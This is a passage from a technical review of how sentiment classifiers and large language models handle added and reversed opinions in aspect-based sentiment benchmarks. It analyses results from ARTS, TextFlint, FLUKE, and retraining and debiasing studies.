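On laptops, MemNet's accuracy falls by only 3 points after REVNON, from 82.2% to 79.3%, while BERT's falls by 21 points. Taken alone, this would suggest that MemNet is much better at ignoring distractor opinions.

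REVTGT suggests otherwise. MemNet's accuracy there falls from 72% to 28%, so it often misses even a reversed opinion about the target. This helps on REVNON, where the correct answer stays the same. BERT responds to more of the changes, so irrelevant ones are more likely to affect its answer.

The plain LSTM in the TextFlint comparison is an extreme example. This kind of network normally gets no information about the target, yet its accuracy after RevNon is 73%, compared with 57% for a BERT classifier that is given the target. On RevTgt, the LSTM scores 19% and the BERT classifier 63%. TextFlint's labelling fault probably widens the RevNon gap, because when the opinion about the target is reversed by accident, the old answer is still marked correct.

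The two reversals are therefore best interpreted together. High scores on both are good evidence that the classifier connects the right words to the target. A high score on REVNON with a very low one on REVTGT suggests that the classifier isn't registering the reversals. A sharp drop on REVNON with a moderate score on REVTGT indicates a whole-sentence classifier.

The laptop half of REVNON also has only 135 sentences, so MemNet's 3-point fall is a net loss of four correct answers, and BERT-PT's score of 83.7% has a 95% interval from about 77% to 90%. Xing and colleagues found no statistically significant fall for MemNet, GatedCNN or TD-LSTM on this subset, but their test (Welch's *t*-test) treats the original and edited sentences as separate samples. A paired test might have detected smaller effects. CapsBERT and BERT-Sent each lost around 40 points, far too much for the sample size or choice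 of test to matter. The restaurant half, with 444 sentences, is more useful for comparing classifiers with similar scores.

### Combining the edits and adding more clauses

Xing and colleagues also applied REVNON and ADDDIFF to the same sentences, making the existing non-target opinions oppose the opinion about the target and adding more opposing opinions.

| Classifier | Laptops: original → REVNON → both | Restaurants: original → REVNON → both |
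|---|---|---|
| TD-LSTM | 83.7 → 77.0 → 68.9 | 88.5 → 75.7 → 66.0 |
| BERT-Sent | 88.1 → 42.2 → 11.9 | 89.9 → 57.2 → 11.9 |
| BERT | 93.3 → 71.9 → 68.1 | 91.4 → 83.3 → 76.6 |
| BERT-PT | 93.3 → 83.7 → 78.5 | 92.6 → 81.8 → 78.6 |

BERT-Sent is now wrong on 88% of the sentences in both sets. Almost every other opinion in these sentences opposes the one about the target, so the overall sentiment is nearly always the wrong answer. BERT-PT loses 15 points on laptops and 14 on restaurants. CapsBERT again differs sharply between the two sets, falling to 24% on laptops but only to 67% on restaurants.

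On these sentences, BERT and BERT-Sent differ by 56 points for laptops and 65 for restaurants. This combination is the study's most sensitive test of whether a classifier uses the target at all.

Xing and colleagues observe that applying both edits lowers accuracy by almost the sum of the separate falls in most cases, and sometimes by more. BERT-PT's accuracy on laptops, for example, fell 14.8 points with both edits, compared with 9.6 for REVNON alone and 2.8 for ADDDIFF alone. But the ADDDIFF figure comes from all 638 laptop instances, while the other two come from the 135 that qualify for REVNON. The excess of 2.4 points is also only about three sentences out of 135. Adding the ADDDIFF clauses to the REVNON sentences left BERT-PT with seven fewer correct answers. It is unclear whether the two edits reinforce each other, because the paper doesn't report ADDDIFF accuracy on those 135 alone.

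In another experiment, using laptop reviews, the researchers added one to five aspects to each sentence and tested three classifiers. As the number rose, BERT-Sent's accuracy fell steeply, BERT-PT's stayed high, and GCN's was in between. If BERT-PT were adding up the sentiment in the whole sentence, five opposing clauses should have made its predictions wrong. But it could also have stayed accurate by giving less weight to the end of the sentence, where ADDDIFF puts the new clauses.

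### Position and pretraining

Xing and colleagues then asked which features of a network go with a high ARS. Among the five classifiers without BERT, TD-LSTM and GCN rank highest on both sets of reviews, and they are the only two designed to use the target's position in the sentence. TD-LSTM processes the sentence from each end towards the target, so the words nearest the target come last and have the most recent influence. AttLSTM, GatedCNN and MemNet use what the target is, but not its position.

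The researchers conclude that position-aware designs are more robust. But with only five networks, two chosen in advance would take the top two places by chance one time in ten, and these networks differ in many other ways. The accuracies for each operation also support the conclusion less consistently than the ARS ranking does. On laptops, GCN loses 14 points on REVNON and 20 on ADDDIFF, while MemNet loses 3 and 8. GCN has a higher ARS because it starts with better accuracy and does better on REVTGT, which doesn't obviously depend on position. On restaurants, GCN does hold up slightly better than MemNet on both distractor tests.

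Ma and colleagues provide a better test of the idea, because they added position information to existing networks and changed nothing else. Their method multiplies the numbers that represent each word by a weight that shrinks with distance from the target. For a word *d* places from a target of *m* words, in a sentence of *n* words, the weight is

weight = 1 − *d*/(*n* − *m*).

In "Tasty burgers but soggy fries", with the burgers as the target, "tasty" gets a weight of 0.75 and "soggy" gets 0.5.

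Four networks that already took the target as input gained between 3 and 7 points of accuracy on ARTS. RoBERTa gained 2.1 points on laptops and 0.4 on restaurants. These figures are averages over five training runs and cover all of ARTS, about a third of which is original sentences.

Ma and colleagues also report a plain LSTM's accuracy on the original reviews, so its results on the edited sentences can be separated out. The weights, this model's only source of information about the target, raised its accuracy from about 40% to 49% on the edited laptop sentences and from about 43% to 51% on the edited restaurant sentences, but by less than 2 points on the original reviews.

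Position information therefore seems to help the older networks, mainly on edited sentences. It may just give them a better shortcut. Ma and colleagues found that targets and their opinion words are usually close together in the benchmark reviews, so preferring nearby words works well there. It would work less well on "The burgers, which arrived late with some soggy fries, were tasty". ADDDIFF also makes the method look better, since it usually puts the distractors far from the target. The researchers do not give separate scores for each operation, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

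A related method, which randomly deletes words and is more likely to delete distant ones, gave mixed results. It lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on ARTS by 3.6 points on laptops and 1.3 on restaurants. Perhaps a network that has already learned to use the whole sentence performs worse when some of it is missing.

Pretraining on large amounts of text makes a bigger difference. BERT's accuracy after REVTGT is at least 27 points higher than any older network's on both sets of reviews, while its lead on the original sentences is much smaller. But BERT-Sent and CapsBERT have the same pretraining, and neither is reliable on the laptop reviews, so pretraining helps a network interpret opinions without ensuring that it connects them to the target.

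BERT-PT ranks first, but the evidence that its additional training on reviews helps is weaker than that ranking suggests. Xing and colleagues call additional pretraining the most effective measure for BERT models, and BERT-PT has a higher ARS than BERT, by 2.4 points on laptops and 4.5 on restaurants. But the results conflict when the operations are considered separately. BERT-PT is 10 points ahead of BERT on restaurants after REVTGT and 5 points behind on laptops. After REVNON, it is 12 points ahead on the small laptop set and 2 points behind on the larger restaurant set. It is ahead on both datasets only after ADDDIFF, by 5 points on one and 1 point on the other.

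How a network uses its pretraining may also matter. Agha and colleagues tested a network that takes its word representations from BERT and keeps them fixed while it trains on the reviews. Its ARS on the 2014 restaurant reviews is 31.5%, close to TD-LSTM's 30.2% and far below BERT's 54.8%. They suggest that the fixed representations are the reason, but the rest of the network also differs from BERT, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. A fairer test would train the same network twice, once with the representations fixed and once with them free to change.

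## Large language models tested with added and reversed sentiment

The nine classifiers that Xing and colleagues ran on ARTS were trained on a few thousand labelled reviews, most of which they could classify without using the target. A prompted model doesn't learn the task from such reviews, so it may not learn to ignore the target. But it can misinterpret its instructions, and its training data may have included the public test sentences.

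The most detailed results with named targets come from GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. In most tests of newer models, including GPT-5, the model classifies the sentiment of a whole sentence, so an added opinion may change the correct answer.

### GPT-3.5 on the TextFlint edits

In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested three OpenAI models on laptop and restaurant reviews edited with TextFlint. They focused on text-davinci-003, then the most advanced GPT-3.5 model, and gave it zero, one or three labelled examples. For each test, they averaged the results from the three prompts that worked best.

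The table shows accuracy before and after each edit. BERT-aspect, judging by its name, is the fine-tuned version that receives the target.

| Reviews | Model | AddDiff | RevNon | RevTgt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | text-davinci-003, no examples | 83.8 → 77.5 | 82.4 → 39.6 | 83.6 → 47.0 |
| Laptops | text-davinci-003, one example | 85.8 → 87.2 | 85.6 → 52.2 | 85.8 → 57.1 |
| Laptops | text-davinci-003, three examples | 85.9 → 88.7 | 85.1 → 55.6 | 86.0 → 59.1 |
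| Laptops | BERT | 83.7 → 70.8 | 85.8 → 43.5 | 83.7 → 46.1 |
| Laptops | BERT-aspect | 82.0 → 73.0 | 82.9 → 51.1 | 82.0 → 54.1 |
| Restaurants | text-davinci-003, no examples | 89.5 → 55.3 | 91.6 → 47.9 | 89.4 → 54.6 |
| Restaurants | text-davinci-003, one example | 92.1 → 78.3 | 92.8 → 65.0 | 92.1 → 66.6 |
| Restaurants | text-davinci-003, three examples | 92.6 → 89.5 | 93.0 → 71.0 | 92.5 → 70.7 |
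| Restaurants | BERT | 90.4 → 55.4 | 90.6 → 53.1 | 90.4 → 38.7 |
| Restaurants | BERT-aspect | 90.3 → 81.2 | 91.4 → 56.2 | 90.3 → 64.7 |

Prompted without examples, text-davinci-003 dropped from 82.4% to 39.6% accuracy on laptop reviews when TextFlint reversed the non-target opinions. Taken at face value, this means the model was wrong more often than right after a change that should not have affected its answers.

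Some of those errors are probably labeling mistakes, because TextFlint's RevNon, unlike the ARTS version, keeps sentences in which the target shares an opinion word with another aspect. Such sentences make up 102 of the 242 laptop instances with more than one aspect. If all of them have the wrong label, a perfect reader would score about 58% on the laptop test and, by the same calculation, 77% on the restaurant test.

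With three examples, text-davinci-003 scored 55.6% and 71.0%, not far below those figures, so it may have interpreted the sentences much more accurately than its scores indicate. The scores without examples are too low for this fault alone to explain.

RevTgt doesn't have this fault, and text-davinci-003 still reached only 59.1% on the laptop data when given three examples. But TextFlint's clumsy negations and doubtful neutral labels affect this test too, so that score also partly reflects flaws in the test data.

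### Why a few examples helped

Three examples raised accuracy by about 3 points on the unedited restaurant sentences and by 34 points on the AddDiff sentences. A likely explanation is that the examples made it clear that the question was about the named aspect. Without them, the model may have judged the whole sentence, as BERT-Sent does. If the examples had mainly taught the model how to format its answer or when to answer "neutral", accuracy on the unedited sentences should have risen more.

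The effect of the prompt's wording fits this explanation. For restaurant AddDiff without examples, the standard deviation across the three prompts was 20 points, so the best and worst prompts were at least 34 points apart. A model that could not separate two opinions should do badly whatever the wording. With three examples, the standard deviation fell to 7.5 points. The variation between prompts was small only for the unedited sentences, although Chen and colleagues describe the variation as small.

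They did not test why the examples helped, and the gain was not consistent across models. The older text-davinci-002's accuracy on restaurant RevNon fell from 69.5% without examples to 68.9% with one and 56.8% with three. When neither model had examples, text-davinci-002 also beat text-davinci-003 on all six edited tests, so the newer model was not always more robust.

The study also tested whole film reviews with inserted summaries, a milder distraction because they add irrelevant text but not necessarily an opposing opinion. Inserting a summary of the film left text-davinci-003's accuracy at about 91.5%, and inserting a summary about a person lowered it from 91.6% to 89.6%. The summary about a person lowered the accuracy of the oldest model, text-davinci-001, from 92.3% to 68.4%. Text-davinci-003's larger problem was that it sometimes answered "neutral" when the prompt allowed only "positive"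 or "negative". It did this more often when given more examples, and with three examples its accuracy on the unedited reviews fell to about 86%.

All three models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Testing with more than one prompt is still useful, because with only one, a researcher could easily have mistaken a misread instruction for an inability to match opinions to aspects, or missed the problem altogether.

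### FLUKE and inserted sentiment words

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested more recent models with 17 kinds of small edit, from spelling mistakes to changes of dialect. For sentiment, they edited sentences from SST-2, a collection of about 11,000 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. One edit inserts a word, phrase or clause that carries sentiment. Their general example changes "She turns her down" to "She coldly turns her down".

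GPT-4o made the edits from written instructions. Four crowdworkers then judged whether each edit followed the instructions and still made sense, and the researchers kept those that most of the reliable workers accepted. For inserted sentiment words, 86% of the edits passed, one of the higher rates in the study, perhaps because adding an adverb is easier than edits such as replacing a word with a compound. The final test has 100 of these sentences.

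The first version of the study covered three fine-tuned models (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) and three prompted ones (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1). A later version added GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which both generate reasoning before they answer. It also introduced a score called unrobustness, or *U*. Suppose that a model is right on *b* sentences before the edit and wrong after it, and wrong on *c* sentences before the edit and right after it. For *n* sentences,

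*U* = 100 × (*b* + *c*)/*n*.

*U* counts new errors and corrected answers equally, so a high *U* means that the edit often changed whether the model was right, but not necessarily for the worse. The change in accuracy is 100 × (*c* − *b*)/*n*, which can be zero even when *U* is large.

The first version instead reported the change in accuracy multiplied by log(accuracy)/log(100). That factor is between 0.97 and 0.99 for these models, so it hardly matters. One version gives the sum of *b* and *c* and the other gives their difference, so both numbers can be calculated if the two versions used the same 100 sentences. They very likely did, because for each of the six models the sum and difference are both even or both odd, as they would have to be with the same sentences.

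| Model | *U* (95% interval) | Change in accuracy, points | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 19 (12.5–27.8) | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-2 | 16 (10.1–24.4) | −8 | 12 | 4 |
| T5 | 12 (7.0–19.8) | +2 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 14 (8.5–22.1) | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 (9.3–23.3) | −1 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 16 (10.1–24.4) | −6 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 11 (6.3–18.6) | not reported | | |
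| DeepSeek R1 | 10 (5.5–17.4) | not reported | | |

BERT had the highest *U*, but its accuracy fell by only one point because nearly half of the changes were corrections. Of the six models with both measures, only GPT-2 had a statistically significant fall in accuracy at the 5% level.

Llama 3.1 was wrong on five of the original sentences and right on all five after the edit. These corrections suggest that many of the inserted words supported the gold label, whereas a distractor should push the model away from it. The test therefore seems to mix words that support the correct label with words that oppose it, and *U* adds their effects together.

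The same problem affects comparisons between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average *U* over all the sentiment edits is 8.0, higher than BERT's 6.5, and Otmakhova and colleagues single it out as less robust than the other large models. But when they changed the capital letters in 99 sentences, six of the seven changes in Claude's results were corrections. Being unstable is different from being easily misled, but it is still a concern because a user cannot know in advance whether an answer will change for better or worse.

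### What the differences in U support

The intervals are too wide to rank the models. The biggest gap is 9 points, between BERT at 19 and DeepSeek R1 at 10. If the two results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that gap is about −1 to 19 points, so even this difference could be due to chance. GPT-5's score of 11 is 3 points below GPT-4o's, but a gap that small on 100 sentences is no evidence of improvement. Every model classified the same sentences, so a paired comparison would be more sensitive, but it would require the individual answers.

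The differences between kinds of edit are more convincing. The average *U* over the eight models is 14.1 for inserted sentiment words, 19.1 for negation and 5.6 over all 17 edits. These two edits have the highest *U* in all eight models. Negation has the higher *U* in seven of them, and the two are almost equal for Llama 3.1.

GPT-5's answers depend much more on added sentiment than on superficial edits. Inserted sentiment words altered 11 in 100 of its results, changes of punctuation altered one in 100, and spelling mistakes and changes of capitals altered none. The published intervals for the zeros run from 0 to 0, which is too narrow, since a true rate of up to about 4% could still produce no changes in 100 sentences. Even 4% is below the bottom of the interval for inserted sentiment words, which is 6.3%.

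Some of those changes may be correct, since SST-2 gives each sentence one label with no target, and inserted sentiment words can change which label is right. In a second round of annotation for FLUKE, people relabelled edited sentences, but the published figures for sentiment cover only the negation edits, so it is unclear whether anyone relabelled the sentences with inserted sentiment words. If nobody did, some of the "new errors" may be correct answers to the edited sentences. If people did, some results may have changed because the label changed while the model's answer stayed the same.

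The annotators had instructions to look for words such as "but" when opinions conflicted, and to use them to find the main sentiment. The models' prompt asked only for 1 if the text was positive and 0 if it was negative. A model could therefore also lose a point on a mixed sentence by following a different convention, and it could not answer that the sentiment was mixed.

### Which kinds of reversal cause errors

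Negation is the FLUKE test closest to reversing an opinion. Annotators changed the label for 53% of the negated sentences, while the original label remained correct for the other 47%. A model could therefore fail either by missing a label change or by changing its answer when the label had stayed the same.

The first version of the study also divides the 96 negated sentences into five types, with examples that are all variations on "They were afraid of the robots". The table gives the net change in the number of correct answers, calculated from the published percentages.

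| Type and example | Sentences | BERT | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" with a verb: "not afraid" | 19 | −3 | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| Opposite word: "fearless" | 15 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Double negation: "not unafraid" | 20 | −5 | −4 | −7 | −2 |
| Partial negation: "seldom afraid" | 27 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Absolute negation: "afraid of none" | 15 | −5 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

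Replacing a word with its opposite caused no net loss of accuracy in the three large language models. REVTGT tries this method first, and the older networks had great trouble with it on ARTS. The result is only suggestive, because there were only 15 sentences and the net figures can hide errors cancelled out by corrections. But it fits the idea that a model trained on a wide range of text can recognize antonyms.

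Double negation was harder, especially for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which misclassified seven of 20 sentences. Models tended to label such sentences negative, including one that says a film is not "without considerable force and truth". That sentence has two negative words but a positive meaning, so the error resembles the word-counting rule. But the error lies in combining words about a single opinion, so it is little evidence of whether a model would confuse the burgers with the fries.

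Some of the expected answers are also debatable. The annotators' instructions used "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as an example of a sentence to treat as negative, while describing its sentiment as vague. A model without this guidance could reasonably label it differently.

### Warning the model about the edit

Otmakhova and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5 how the text had been changed, using one line at the start of the prompt, such as a statement that the text had changed from the active to the passive voice. With this line, *U* did not change for inserted sentiment words or negation, and its average over all the sentiment edits rose by 0.2 points.

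This doesn't show that GPT-5 can't ignore a distractor, because the warning described the edit without telling the model to ignore it. If the added opinion really was part of the verdict, ignoring it would have been a mistake. A better test would give the model a reason to disregard the added opinion. For example, an instruction to judge only the acting would be a reason to disregard praise for the music. Although the score was unchanged, GPT-5 may not have changed its answers on the same 11 sentences each time. Unlike GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, it ran at a setting that allows its answers to vary between runs, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the edit.

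### Whether robustness follows from accuracy

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) come close to arguing that models become robust simply by becoming accurate. If so, separate robustness tests would matter less as accuracy rose. They took 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science questions, and ran nine openly available models on 24 versions of every example. The versions kept the same meaning but changed the wording, the examples in the prompt or the setting for randomness, or included random strings of characters.

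The researchers counted a model as consistent on an example only if it gave the same answer in all 24 versions. Across the pairs of models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On the film reviews, where all the models were 95% to 97% accurate, consistency ranged from 81% to 94%. If each model's errors had fallen at random among the versions, consistency would have been only 33% to 54%. The errors were therefore concentrated in a few difficult reviews, and most reviews were easy in every version.

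That is good evidence that rewording the task rarely affects a model that already performs it well. Similarly, misspellings and stray capitals in FLUKE had no effect on GPT-5's sentiment accuracy. But its answers changed on 11% of the sentences with added sentiment and 17% of those with negation, so a model that is stable under harmless edits may still be unstable under edits that involve sentiment.

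Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also found that no type of change was much more disruptive than another, and they suggest that all of them act as a kind of noise. In FLUKE's sentiment results, however, two edits were much more disruptive than the other fifteen, probably because both can alter the meaning. When the meaning changes, the model's answer no longer needs to stay the same.

The 92.4% also comes mostly from comparing tasks of very different difficulty, so it is less informative about two models with similar accuracy on the same task. On the film reviews, accuracy varied by 2 points while consistency varied by 13. On a reading task, two models whose accuracy differed by one point had consistencies of 78% and 56%. CapsBERT's laptop results on ARTS are a clearer example, since its ordinary accuracy nearly matched BERT's.

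Ashury-Tahan and colleagues recognise that their conclusions may not extend to edits that change the meaning, or to closed models, which they did not test. Their suggestion that researchers could pay less attention to robustness is reasonable for paraphrases of easy tasks but remains a hypothesis for added or reversed opinions.

### The missing results for current models

No ARTS scores for the newest large language models have been found. The 2023 study tested sentiment toward specific targets, but it used outdated models and some faulty labels. FLUKE tested GPT-5, but not on this task. Neither study can show how often an opinion about the fries would determine a current model's answer about the burgers.

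Recent work on aspect-based sentiment has focused on accuracy. Liskowski and Jankowski trained models that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by up to 10 points, but the comparison used unedited reviews. Their models would be useful in a distractor test because they can answer "mixed" or "unknown" as well as the usual three labels, and because they predict both the overall sentiment of a text and the sentiment towards each aspect. If an added complaint changed the overall label but not the label for the burgers, the two answers together would be much stronger evidence that the model had identified the target correctly than either answer alone.

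Such a test would take little effort, since ARTS has only 5,407 short texts, including the originals. The restaurant half has 1,120 sentences with added opinions, enough to measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 2 percentage points. With FLUKE's 100 sentences, the margin is 6 points or more. Repeating the test with several prompts would show whether any failures came from the prompt's wording, as many of GPT-3.5's apparently did.

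## Retraining experiments and what their gains show

If the classifiers failed on ARTS because the 2014 reviews seldom contain opposing opinions, training the same networks on sentences that do contain them should prevent many of the failures.

Scores nearly always rise after such retraining. This may be because the network has learned to connect each opinion with its target, or because it has picked up a pattern in the new sentences that also holds in the test. The best way to tell which is to test the retrained network on edits unlike those in its training data.

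### Training on mixed reviews and on generated edits

Xing and colleagues tried two changes to the training data. In the first, they trained on MAMS, the dataset of mixed restaurant sentences. In the second, they applied REVTGT, REVNON and ADDDIFF to the 2014 training reviews and trained on the originals and the edited versions together. This second change is called adversarial training, which here means training on the same kinds of edits that appear in the test.

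The table gives the Aspect Robustness Score (ARS), in percent, for six of their nine classifiers.

| Classifier | Restaurants: ordinary training | Restaurants: MAMS | Restaurants: adversarial | Laptops: ordinary training | Laptops: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-LSTM | 30.2 | 41.6 | 62.8 | 22.6 | 54.9 |
| GCN | 24.7 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 19.9 | 56.4 |
| BERT-Sent (not given the target) | 10.9 | 13.0 | 45.8 | 17.4 | 53.9 |
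| CapsBERT | 55.4 | 61.4 | 75.8 | 25.9 | 61.2 |
| BERT | 54.8 | 62.8 | 74.8 | 50.9 | 65.7 |
| BERT-PT | 59.3 | 62.8 | 74.6 | 53.3 | 66.9 |

BERT's score on restaurants rose from 54.8% to 62.8% with MAMS and to 74.8% with adversarial training. The network's design stayed the same, so the ordinary training data must be responsible for at least some of the failures.

Xing and colleagues think adversarial training did better than training on MAMS because the generated edits cover every way of changing the non-target opinions. A simpler explanation is that the same program produced both the training edits and the test examples.

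The MAMS result doesn't have this problem, since customers wrote those sentences. MAMS has over three times as many training examples as the 2014 restaurant reviews (11,186 against 3,452), so BERT's gain may come partly from the extra data. But BERT-Sent, which isn't given the target, was trained on the same extra data and gained only 2 points. This makes sense if MAMS mainly trains a network to use the target. BERT's 8-point gain from MAMS is therefore better evidence of improved target use than its 20-point gain from adversarial training.

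Xing and colleagues also generated edits of the MAMS test sentences. For a BERT classifier trained on MAMS, ARS was 23 points lower than original accuracy, compared with 28 points lower for BERT on the restaurant reviews. They conclude that harder training data makes networks more robust. But part of the difference comes from the scoring, because small groups are easier to pass, and about 41% of the MAMS groups contain only an original and an ADDDIFF sentence, compared with 24% of the restaurant groups.

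### The classifier that cannot see the target

BERT-Sent's input doesn't specify which aspect to classify, but adversarial training raised its ARS on laptops from 17.4% to 53.9%. This is slightly above the 53.3% that BERT-PT, the best of the nine classifiers, achieved with ordinary training, even though ARS is meant to test whether a classifier's output reflects the sentiment toward the right aspect.

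Some of that gain is legitimate. Many REVTGT sentences have only one aspect, so judging the whole sentence is enough. Training on many reversed opinions also exposes a network to more antonyms and uses of "not", and BERT-Sent can benefit from this as much as any other classifier.

The scoring rule limits how much of the gain can come from reading reversed opinions better. Every group contains an ADDDIFF sentence, so a classifier's ARS cannot exceed its ADDDIFF accuracy. With ordinary training, BERT-Sent's ADDDIFF accuracy on laptops was 34.6%, so learning to read every reversed opinion perfectly could have raised its ARS to no more than that. At least 19 of the 36.5 points it gained therefore required more correct answers on sentences with added clauses. The same calculation for restaurants gives at least 15 of 35 points.

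BERT-Sent has no legitimate way to improve much on those sentences. Once the program has added "service is severely slow" to a compliment about the burgers, the sentence has two aspects, and the correct label depends on which one is the target. But the program has habits that reveal the answer:

- It always puts the added clauses at the end, where a network can learn to ignore them.
- It always adds opinions that differ from the one on the target, so a complaint at the end suggests that the answer isn't "negative".
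- It adds short phrases, often without articles, which a network could learn to recognise.

Xing and colleagues did not test which of these BERT-Sent had learned. Moving the added clauses to the front would test the first, and adding clauses that agree with the target would test the second. A network that answers the opposite of the added clause would get those agreeing examples wrong.

REVNON is harder to pass with such tricks. Reversing the first opinion in "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" gives "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries". If the target is the burgers, this is the REVTGT sentence and the correct answer is negative. It can also be the REVNON sentence for the fries, in which case the correct answer is positive. A classifier that doesn't use the target gives the same answer both times, so it must get one wrong.

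REVNON sentences appear in 40% of the restaurant groups but only 21% of the laptop groups, which may be why BERT's lead over BERT-Sent after adversarial training is 29 points on restaurants and 12 on laptops. The restaurant scores are therefore more trustworthy. Even on restaurants, BERT-Sent gained more from adversarial training than BERT did, so the size of a gain is weak evidence of whether a network has learned to use its target.

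### The cost on ordinary reviews

Xing and colleagues don't report how adversarial training affected accuracy on the original reviews. Agha and colleagues do, for restaurant reviews from the 2015 and 2016 SemEval competitions. They used the three operations to expand the 2015 training set from 1,210 to 3,938 instances and the 2016 set from 1,769 to 5,640. The table shows their neural network's results in percent.

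| Measure | 2015: ordinary → adversarial | 2016: ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original reviews | 77.1 → 76.6 | 86.7 → 83.3 |
| Accuracy on the generated test set | 62.0 → 76.9 | 67.3 → 84.9 |
| ARS | 24.2 → 57.6 | 30.5 → 70.9 |

The generated test set includes the original reviews. Without them, accuracy on the 2016 edited sentences works out at about 58% before adversarial training and 86% after it. The network was much less accurate on the edited sentences than on the originals before this training, and slightly more accurate on them afterward.

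Better understanding alone does not readily explain why the reviews become easier to classify after a program adds contradictory opinions and clumsy negations. This is partly because the program reverses only explicitly worded opinions, which are easier to classify. The rest of the effect may well come from patterns in the program's edits, as with BERT-Sent.

The loss on the original reviews is small by comparison, at about 21 of 623 instances in 2016 and about 3 of 559 in 2015. Agha and colleagues suggest that the added sentences changed the mix of the training data. Most of the original opinions are positive, so reversing them creates many new negative examples, while the ordinary test reviews remain mostly positive. Kaushik and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained BERT on film reviews with reversed verdicts.

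Agha and colleagues also tested a hybrid that first applies hand-built rules about sentiment words and uses the network only when the rules are inconclusive. Its accuracy on the original reviews fell by about 1.5 points in both years.

### Training on one kind of edit and testing on the others

Liu and colleagues tested most directly whether a gain carries over to unfamiliar edits. They trained a large RoBERTa classifier on the original reviews plus versions with the target's opinion reversed, then measured its accuracy on each ARTS operation separately. They also trained another classifier with added clauses, using their own method. All figures are averages over five training runs.

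| Reviews | Training data | REVTGT | REVNON | ADDDIFF | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | Original reviews | 61.5 | 83.7 | 80.5 | 59.1 |
| Laptops | With reversed targets | 74.2 | 55.1 | 66.6 | 61.6 |
| Laptops | With added clauses (Liu method) | 64.4 | 85.8 | 84.6 | 64.6 |
| Restaurants | Original reviews | 64.0 | 84.8 | 87.5 | 59.5 |
| Restaurants | With reversed targets | 82.3 | 69.9 | 82.1 | 64.3 |
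| Restaurants | With added clauses (Liu method) | 65.7 | 86.0 | 89.3 | 63.3 |

Training on reversed targets improved accuracy on REVTGT but lowered it sharply elsewhere. On laptops, accuracy fell by 29 points on REVNON and 14 on ADDDIFF. The network seems to have replaced one surface cue with another, treating an inserted "not" or an unusual antonym as a sign that the label has changed, whichever aspect the word describes.

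The damage was smaller on the restaurant data, perhaps because more restaurant sentences have a second aspect. When the program changes the opinion of the burgers to "terrible" but leaves the fries "crispy", the network has to identify which opinion applies to the target. A reversed sentence with only one aspect doesn't train the network to do this.

ARS rose in both cases, by 2.5 points on laptops and 4.8 on restaurants, so the network would look more robust if only ARS were reported, even though it had become much easier to distract. REVTGT was the operation the classifier failed most often, and it applies to far more sentences than REVNON, so a large gain on REVTGT can outweigh a larger loss on REVNON.

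### Penalising changes in the answer

In Liu and colleagues' own method, the program only adds opposing clauses, at the start or end of the sentence, and nobody corrects the grammar. The label stays the same, so the program doesn't need to find the words that express the opinion about the target.

The network then trains on pairs consisting of an original sentence *x* and its noisy version *x*′. For the correct label *y*, the quantity to minimise is

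loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*′) + α × *D*.

The first two terms penalise wrong answers on either version. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities for the two versions differ, and α sets its weight. If the network gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 after the program adds a complaint, both answers are right, but *D* still penalises the difference between the two probabilities.

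For large RoBERTa on restaurants, this penalty accounts for the whole gain in ARS. Adding the noisy sentences alone barely changed the score, from 59.5% to 59.3%, and adding the penalty raised it to 63.3%. The weaker BERT classifier gained 6.6 points from the noisy sentences alone and another 2.1 from the penalty.

Accuracy also rose slightly on edits that the method had not imitated. REVTGT accuracy rose by 3.0 points for laptops and 1.7 for restaurants, and REVNON accuracy rose by 2.1 and 1.2. The laptop gain on REVNON amounts to only about three sentences. Accuracy on the original reviews also rose, by about a point. Together, these gains suggest that the network learned more than a trick for handling added clauses.

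The ADDDIFF gains are less convincing because the training data contained the same kind of edit. Varying the position of the clauses helped. Without the penalty, ARS was 0.8 points lower when clauses were added only at the end, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to ignore late text. But the added opinions still always oppose the target's, so they can help the network infer the answer. After training, the network did slightly better on the sentences with added clauses than on the originals.

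### Removing information inside the network

Other researchers have changed the network instead of the training data. They train their classifiers without ARTS edits, so no gain can come from learning patterns in how the program makes those edits.

Chang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Variational Information Bottleneck for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, call their method CVIB. It trains an ordinary BERT-based network together with a pruned copy. Each layer of BERT represents every word as 768 numbers, and the pruned copy multiplies each number by a learned weight, some of which shrink to zero. For each layer, training minimises

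β × *I*(previous layer; this layer) − *I*(this layer; label),

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards the network for discarding information, and the second for keeping whatever helps to predict the label. A further term pulls the two networks' representations of the same sentence together and pushes different sentences apart. Only the pruned copy classifies new sentences.

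In *DINER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead try to subtract the biases. More than half of the targets in the 2014 data occur with only one polarity, so a network can learn, for example, that steak is usually good. DINER trains one branch on the target alone, one on the review alone and one on both. When it classifies a sentence, it subtracts the score that the target's name alone would have produced. It also subtracts from the review branch an estimate of what the surrounding context usually contributes.

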